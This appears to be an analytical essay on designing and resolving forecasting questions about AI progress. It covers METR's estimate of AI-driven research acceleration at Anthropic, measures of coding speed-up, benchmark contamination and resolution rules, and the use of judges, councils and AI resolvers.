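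The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the measured baseline, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5. METR's team was not unanimous, and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

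Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and METR says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A twofold acceleration is a reasonable central estimate, but a resolver couldn't use the public evidence to distinguish 1.8 from 2.2.

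### Faster workers and faster progress

Many figures for the speed-up in 2026 are much higher or lower than METR's, mainly because they measure different things. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study of programmers and a staff survey at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts lines of code and warns that the result almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

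| Measure | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of programmers | 1.04 to 1.2 | People who expected AI to help were less likely to take part |
| Anthropic staff survey on coding, April 2026 | 4 | Staff judged their own speed |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Informal Anthropic polls, October 2026 | 12 | Staff voted with emoji reactions |
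| Anthropic's overall progress, October 2026 | 1.9 | Mostly well-specified tasks |

A twelvefold speed-up for researchers can be compatible with a twofold speed-up in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find.

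That is close to the twelvefold figure from the polls, but the agreement depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. For an algorithmic speed-up of 2.5, the required labour speed-up would be under four if labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and over 20 if it had a weight of 0.3. Self-reports are also weak evidence on their own. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

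The choice of measure can change a forecast by years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe a simple model in which the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that coding was twice as fast in August 2026, that the doubling time was five months, and that full automation of coding would come at a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. Starting instead from a speed-up of 4, the staff survey's figure, gives September 2027, and starting from a speed-up of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030.

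### Milestones without an event

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a series of milestones that would matter much more than a benchmark score:

- An *Automated Coder* can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can fully automate AI research, with judgement about experiments as good as the best human researcher's.
- A *Superintelligent AI Researcher* is ahead of the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one.
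- A *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI* at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *Artificial Superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional.

A YES to any of these questions would be very informative, but no public event would settle them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the researcher milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. No company will ever face that choice. Companies could keep human staff for legal reasons long after passing the milestone, or dismiss them before reaching it to save money. A resolver would have to judge from private information what a company would prefer.

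METR's assessment moved the project's forecasts much earlier. In August 2026 the three authors' median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. In November all the new update's authors expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

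Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They were right to shorten their timelines after that surprise. But they name METR's report as the largest single influence, and Cotra's post draws on the same report, so her shorter timelines and theirs don't independently confirm each other.

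The new forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the update calls for a pause. If companies took that advice, the forecasts' main condition would not hold and nobody could score them in the usual way. A question writer would need to define how long a delay counts as "substantial", since a few weeks would barely affect the forecasts and two years would make them irrelevant.

### Paid work

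The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, is much easier to use in a forecasting question than those milestones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Anthropic's comparison gave about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

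A question about whether an agent will reach 50% on the index would test whether AI can finish varied jobs that people pay for. This makes the index a useful check on METR's finding, which applies mostly to well-specified tasks. The index's rise suggests that AI is also getting better at work that people have to judge as a whole. But the projects are still a test, so a YES wouldn't establish that clients had stopped hiring freelancers or that wages had fallen. Clients may also care about revisions, trust and legal responsibility.

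The score is harder to interpret as a sign of dangerous autonomy. If a harmful plan needed three steps as hard as a typical project, and the agent had a 41% chance at each, it would complete the plan only 7% of the time. But an agent that could recognise its mistakes and try again would do much better. A question about paid work therefore gives some warning of what agents can do alone, but it should be paired with a separate test of whether they can recover from failure.

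### How a danger can go unrecorded

A question about public models may resolve late because a company's strongest models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress jumping once and then returning to its old pace, but that this pattern no longer fits once Anthropic's internal models are included. A question that counts only released models could have resolved NO while the company was already using something stronger. But if a question counts internal models, the resolver must trust the company's scores. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

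Safeguards can also hide a capability. In the 2025 biology survey, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. By that estimate, the measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk. A question about AI-enabled attacks would then be less likely to resolve YES, even though the models would be just as capable.

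This is why it matters that Active Site removed the safeguards from some models. A trial with public models measures what a novice can get from them today, while a trial without safeguards comes closer to measuring what would happen if someone stole a model or broke its restrictions. Both are worth asking about, but a question that doesn't specify which kind of trial counts could resolve either way.

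Companies also judge whether their own thresholds have been met, as with the questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research that is met if the company observes *or expects* that progress has doubled, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August 2026 its public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

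Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 9 Anthropic published a document saying it didn't consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic said that the company *had* met it, "based on what we expect from future models". The statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress.

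A question about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met would have resolved YES on November 10, but one about whether Anthropic would find that Mythos 5.2 met it would have resolved NO. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a resolver who checked only those places would have missed the declaration. The YES would show that Anthropic expected progress to double, based on partly secret forecasts, not that it had doubled.

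### Measuring harm or acting on early signs

Asking about harm directly avoids arguments over whether the outcome matters. Early proxies can cause false alarms, as the virology exam may have done. Experts had associated a pass with a fivefold increase in risk, but a later laboratory trial with models from the same year found no clear benefit for novices. If governments had imposed costly restrictions because of the exam alone, the trial results would have made the next warning harder to believe.

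Questions about rare disasters provide almost no information until the disaster happens. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to have raised the annual risk of a large epidemic to 1.5% or left it at 0.3%. After a year without an epidemic, the reader's belief in the higher risk should fall from 50% to 49.7%. After ten years, it should still be 47%. An epidemic in the first year would raise it to 83%, but by then at least 100,000 people would have died, and investigators might not be able to establish whether AI had helped.

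Smaller incidents are more frequent, so they could provide earlier evidence, but they also depend on who chooses to attack, who notices and what the victims disclose. Cotra considered METR's report much stronger evidence about AI risk than an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That is one person's view, but it illustrates how measuring a trend can be more informative than an incident.

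Early proxies are necessary when prevention takes time. Lawmakers, for example, can't wait for an epidemic to prove that genetic orders should be screened. Anthropic's rule that an expected doubling is enough follows the same reasoning, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done.

An early proxy is more useful if the people who rely on it decide beforehand what they will do after a YES. If a model passes a virology exam, that could justify paying for a large laboratory trial of the model without its safeguards. A false alarm on the exam would then lead only to an unnecessary trial, which costs little compared with the harm a dangerous model might cause. If novices clearly do better with the model in the trial, that could justify stricter controls on access. This approach works less well for AI research, where a trial may take months and models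 may improve substantially before it ends. A company may therefore have to slow down while the evidence is still ambiguous.

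## Judges, fallback clauses and replacement questions

The writer of a capability question that has to last for years can name a person or panel to decide hard cases, or write rules in advance for foreseeable failures, such as a new edition of a benchmark or a source that stops publishing. Rules let forecasters know beforehand how the question will resolve, but a judge can deal with problems the writer didn't foresee.

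### Choosing a judge

Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), an early version of the question about four tests, sends disputes to a panel made up of the question's author and two AI experts "chosen in good faith by him." The majority wins, so the author needs only one of his two picks to agree with him. If each expert independently had a 60% chance of agreeing, he would win 84% of the time. A forecaster who expects a dispute should therefore focus mostly on predicting the author's view. Metaculus' later guidelines reserve resolution for the site's administrators and tell writers not to give authors that power, so the panel may never meet.

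One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Naming one outside judge saved the organisers from having to define AGI, but the outcome also depends on Bostrom's health, his interest and his willingness to commit himself. The 1% could mean a 1% chance of AGI that Bostrom would certainly recognise, or equally a 5% chance of AGI and a 20% chance that he would say so.

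The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has the narrower job of verifying a declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It can reject a premature claim, but it has nothing to verify if OpenAI doesn't declare AGI. A forecasting question that relied on the panel would therefore be unlikely to resolve YES wrongly, but it could easily resolve YES too late.

### When the judge leaves

The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, which left that market and related markets with deadlines up to 2048 without a judge. The description required an AI that could, among other things, learn quickly and learn from experience, but it included no test.

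One trader, apparently acting as a moderator, proposed settling the markets by the rules of another Manifold market about a demanding Turing test. Others replied that such a test doesn't cover learning from experience. They also thought AI would pass it late, because AI companies try to stop their models from deceiving people. The proposer admitted betting heavily on NO. Another trader wanted moderators without a stake, and pointed out that people were already trading on which criteria might replace the old ones. That trader leaned towards cancelling the markets, but others objected that this would take back profits years after people had made them.

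The choice probably didn't matter for the 2026 deadline, which traders gave a 5% chance. For the later deadlines it could decide the outcome.

Naming a deputy judge when the question opens avoids most of this. Metaculus does something similar for questions it thinks could be among the top 1% in impact. It assigns each one a Resolution Council of one or more people, and may replace a member who is unavailable.

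People can also appoint a judge late. Gil describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter settled it. Appointing a judge late is much easier for two bettors who know each other than for hundreds of traders with money on opposite sides.

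### What a standing council could settle

In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced a standing council of AI researchers to make more questions forecastable. The council's main advantage is that it could rule on questions that no public event would settle.

Suppose that in 2000 someone had asked whether, by 2020, an AI would play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. By 2020 the methods almost certainly existed, but perhaps nobody had applied them to Othello. In that case, the question would resolve NO if read literally. A council could instead rule on whether a team with 2020's methods and a stated budget would very probably have succeeded. The same approach would help with *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in the weak-AGI question, because a model might be able to master it even if nobody has run the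 test.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) worded many of its questions in terms of a council's best estimate, for instance of the computing power behind the largest training run. It adds that this works only if a council is willing to make the effort. For one question, about the extinction risk from a model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power, it says a council might defeat the purpose, since its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. Whether the members would know more seems a good test of when to use a council. By the deadline, they may have learned how large a training run was but still know no more than the forecasters about how close it came to disaster.

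### The panel that will judge its own forecasts

The expert panel LEAP will be its own judge of the pace of AI progress. At the end of 2030, its members will say whether a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matches what happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cancer cures. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but hasn't transformed much.

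Asking for the best match lets the question resolve even if no scenario comes true in detail. But Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents couldn't choose "none". If AI does less than even the slow scenario describes, panelists will still have to pick a scenario, presumably the slow one, so a large vote for "slow" wouldn't show that AI had reached that scenario's level.

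The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Since the dispute over its first report, the institute has presented these figures as expected shares of the panel's vote instead of probabilities.

Nobody can recover the panelists' probabilities from their answers. Two panelists who are both 60% sure of rapid progress can give different answers. If the first expects 80% of the panel to pick "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, she answers 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10, or 52%. The second expects a more divided panel, at 60% and 20%, and answers 44%.

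The panel's size gives it one strength as a judge. It has more than 330 experts, so a single vote moves the result by about 0.3 percentage points, and a member gains almost nothing by voting to make an old forecast look good.

### AI resolvers

An AI resolver is cheaper than a human panel and has no members who might retire. Bosse and colleagues used one on 1,499 questions. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved the 131 on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 questions by hand. The AI system had made four errors on those, giving two wrong answers and answering two questions it should have annulled. The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

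The missed annulments matter most for capability questions, because a resolver that nearly always finds an answer would hide the failures that happen to long-running questions. The human expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the AI annulled only one of those. Three cases are far too few to establish a firm rate, but if 3% of the full set deserved annulment, that would be about 45 questions, and the system annulled five. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini copies alone would have annulled none.

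One question was whether a US government department would list certain grants on its website between two dates. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date in the right period and answered. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify this or looked up archived copies of the page. The AI agents also had trouble with search forms and long PDFs, and with establishing that an obscure event had not happened.

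Most capability questions would be harder to resolve than these. The test questions were mainly about politics, economics and court cases, they ran for less than three months, and the system had already filtered out those that another AI judged impossible to resolve automatically. Newer models are probably better at searching, but the study doesn't test whether they could apply a loose standard such as "AGI".

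A question could name the exact AI model and prompt that will resolve it. Forecasters could then test the model on invented cases before they forecast, which few human judges would put up with. This works only if the company that runs the model keeps it available until the question resolves.

### Are people forecasting the judge?

The usual objection to these methods is that forecasters end up thinking about the judge instead of AI. If Bostrom has unusual views on what counts as AGI, the best forecaster on the question he judges may be the person who has read the most of his work.

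One reply is that written rules have a similar problem, because forecasters have to predict what the people who run the test will do. On Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a trader reported a rough poll of METR staff. On average, 12 of them gave a 68% chance that the longest time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a comparable figure. But they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would avoid an ambiguous ending. Multiplying the two gives about a 41% chance of a clear YES. In November METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, but on new tasks, so a resolver would still have to decide whether the figure was comparable.

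Judges can also make their rulings easier to predict. Suppose forecasters think a judge is equally likely to be strict, with a 20% chance of ruling YES by the deadline, or lenient, with a 60% chance. They should answer 40%, even though neither kind of judge has a 40% chance of ruling YES. If the judge publishes rulings on five hypothetical AI systems when the question opens, forecasters can tell whether the judge is strict or lenient and focus on predicting AI capabilities. Drawing several judges from a large pool also helps, but it doesn't remove a bias that the whole pool shares.

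I would not expect either remedy to rescue a question that gives one person an undefined word.

 Both work better when the judge only has to decide whether a documented fact fits a fairly clear rule.

### Rules for failures that can be foreseen

Good rules reduce the need for a judge. One such rule is a *statement of purpose*, which can go at the start of a question, such as "This question tracks whether AI can fix bugs in unfamiliar code." The resolver uses the statement only when the other rules give no answer. It has to be narrow, because "This question tracks AI progress" would support almost any ruling.

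A *pinned version* fixes which edition of a benchmark counts. It should cover the set-up as well as the problems. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software, environments and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. A rule that pinned only the list of problems would not have covered this upgrade. But a pinned version can go out of use, leaving the resolver with no new scores.

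*Permitted settings* are the conditions under which a system may take the test. The AI Digest surveys allow tools and supporting software, but the AI may not cost more than paying people to reach the same result. The 2026 edition explains how to calculate that budget. Suppose five problems would cost $20, $40, $60, $100 and $400 in human wages, and an AI solves three of them. The three cheapest add up to $120. Each of the two unsolved problems adds $60, the highest cost among those three, so the AI may spend $240. If the budget were the full human cost of all five problems, the AI could spend $620 to solve three.

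A ranked list of fallback sources prevents a resolver from choosing a source after seeing what each one reports. Without one, Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent, unless the question is explicitly limited to one publisher. Some questions allow a provisional answer, which Metaculus can correct when final figures arrive.

The choice of source can matter even on a familiar benchmark. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* was to settle on the highest *verified* score, while its *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* used the companies' own press releases.

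With a *review date*, someone must check, perhaps twice a year, whether the test still works. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, so an annual review could easily have come too late.

A *public log of edits* records what changed and when, so people can tell which version each forecast was about. The 2025 AI Digest survey shows why this is useful. Its organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after it opened, and Epoch AI found that some people had reasoned from the older, lower figure for SWE-bench Verified. The outcome for OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, also changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error.

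Finally, the writer can open a *successor question* on a harder test while the old one is still running. If the same people forecast both for six months, readers can see how the two sets of forecasts relate. When the old question closes, readers are then less likely to mistake a lower probability on the new one for a change of mind about AI.

Drafting these clauses takes time, and a commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that many people wouldn't bother to ask questions if every one needed Metaculus' level of precision. A sensible creator may be enough for a market that closes next month, but the full set of clauses makes more sense for a question that will run for years or that policymakers will quote.

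### Editing an open question or closing it

If a flaw turns up while a question is open, the writer can fix the rules or close the question. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after opening, mainly to be fair to people who have already forecast. It is more willing to clarify a question that is new, contradicts itself, or lacks a detail that can be added without changing the meaning much.

The edit harms forecasters who don't notice it. Suppose a forecaster gave 80% under the old rules, and the edit cuts the true chance of a YES to 40%. If she leaves her forecast alone, her expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or 0.40. If she updates to 40%, it is 0.24. Withdrawing from a question on Metaculus stops future scoring, but earlier forecasts still count.

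Some question writers say in advance that they may change the rules. The criteria for Manifold's main AGI market are "still in draft form", and its creators may revise them to fit the spirit of the question. Traders know this when they bet, but they have to predict edits to the criteria as well as progress in AI.

Annulling a question protects forecasters but discards information, including the forecasts of anyone who anticipated the change in AI. If the old rules can still resolve the question, it is usually better to keep them, add a warning and open a successor question. Editing the rules is better for small gaps found early. Annulment should be reserved for questions that the old rules can no longer resolve.

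### Rewriting the SWE-bench question

The 2025 survey asked what the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be by the end of that year. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* copied the question and its rules, and AI Digest would supply the answer. The rules covered cost and unfair advantages, and barred using the hidden tests to pick the best of several attempts. Given evidence that contamination had substantially raised performance, scores would be "accordingly adjusted or disqualified".

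A fuller version might have had the clauses below.

| Proposed clause | Test against what happened |
|---|---|
| **Purpose:** to learn how well AI fixes bugs in unfamiliar Python code. | It wouldn't have changed the answer, but "unfamiliar" tells readers why memorised fixes matter. |
| **Version:** all 500 problems, with the tests as they stood on opening day. Omitted problems count as failures. | A trader noted that OpenAI reported scores on 477 problems. A score of 80% on those would count as 76.3%. |
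| **Settings:** one answer per problem, no access to hidden tests or later project history, and a human-cost budget. | The survey had a similar rule, and the benchmark's leaderboard accepted only one answer per problem, so this would probably have changed little. |
| **Sources, in order:** developers' reports that meet the settings, the benchmark's leaderboard, then Epoch AI's page as of January 15, 2026. | It probably gives 80.9%, the survey's answer. The fixed date keeps out Epoch AI's February upgrade. |
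| **Contamination:** the published score stands, with a note estimating the effect of any leak. | It avoids an adjustment of unknown size after the audit of February 2026. |
| **Review:** on July 1 and October 1, engineers check 30 random problems. | It would very likely have revealed the faulty tests before the question closed. |
| **Successor:** a question on a harder benchmark opens once the best score passes 70%. | The best score was 74.5% by mid-2025, leaving about half a year of overlap. |
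| **Judge:** a named person and a deputy, neither of whom forecasts, publish their reasons. | Events didn't test this, because the score itself caused no major dispute. |

The contamination clause makes the biggest difference. The 31 problems that GPT-5.2 seemed to have solved from memory account for 6.2 percentage points. If the record-holder had benefited as much from memory, and a resolver had applied the original rule by subtracting those points, the answer would have fallen from 80.9% to 74.7%, moving the winning range on Manifold from 75–85% to 70–75%. Another resolver could reasonably have subtracted nothing, since the audit didn't measure how much memory had helped the record-holder.

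Letting the published score stand makes the outcome predictable, but it also rewards forecasters for anticipating leaks. A second question on newly written problems would measure the ability better than an improvised correction to the score.

The review clause works only if someone pays to inspect the problems themselves. Checking the scores alone would have revealed nothing alarming in July. But about 16% of the problems were faulty, judging by those OpenAI audited, so a random sample of 30 should contain about five. The chance of drawing no faulty problems is 0.84³⁰, or about 0.5%. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each problem. Doing the same for 30 problems would be expensive, and a quicker check would miss some faults.

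The inspection would also have helped people interpret the ceiling. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model at some point, which seemed to leave room above 80.9%, and it doubted that flawed problems explained the stall. But if none of the faulty problems could be solved honestly, the ceiling was about 84%. For models to have reached 87% between them, either some of the faulty problems were solvable after all or models had passed them from memory.

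Any benchmark named in the successor clause would also have needed checking. SWE-Bench Pro was the obvious candidate, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's dashboard would switch to it. It covers four programming languages, while the original covers only Python. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken, so a successor question based on it would have had a worse fault than the one it was meant to avoid.

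### What the 2026 survey changed

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and made several changes in response to the previous year's problems. The question texts now name Eli Lifland as the final judge. He also made the decisions for 2025, but that year's SWE-bench question didn't mention him. The new benchmark rules also let him count a model released in 2026 but tested after the year ends, provided the delay gave it no unfair advantage. This helps with slow evaluators such as METR, but makes the closing date less definite.

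The question on public opinion has a proper list of fallbacks. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* reproduces the question's rules. They accept two wordings of a YouGov poll and let the judge accept a comparable third. If YouGov runs no such poll in the last six months of 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous.

The survey also moved towards measures that can outlast one benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies a question that uses Epoch AI's official values at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has revised its method. But if the scores "change their meaning", Lifland may convert them to the old scale or call the question ambiguous, and the rules set no threshold for how large the change must be.

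Another question, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, is resolved by fitting a line through the record-setting models of the 12 months up to the latest record, so a single odd result matters less than it would for a question about the longest horizon. It can still be resolved if METR stops publishing. One trader calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would have been 3.7 months.

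The survey's rules allow a new METR task suite if it is a clear successor, with comparable difficulty for tasks of the same length. This is more robust than the rule in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, which might have cancelled the market if METR had dropped its headline figure and moved to very different tests. But METR's November tasks were harder, and may be harder even than old tasks of the same length. If the best horizon went from 5 hours to 27 in a year, it doubled every 4.9 months. If the same models would have reached 100 hours on the old suite, it would have doubled every 2.8 months. Those answers are several ranges apart on Manifold. Lifland would have to decide between them, because the rules don't cover a successor whose difficulty isn't comparable.

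The contamination rule is unchanged from 2025. It is even harder to apply to the capability index, because the index combines 37 benchmarks. A resolver who found a leak in one of them would have to estimate the leak's effect on that benchmark and then recalculate the index.
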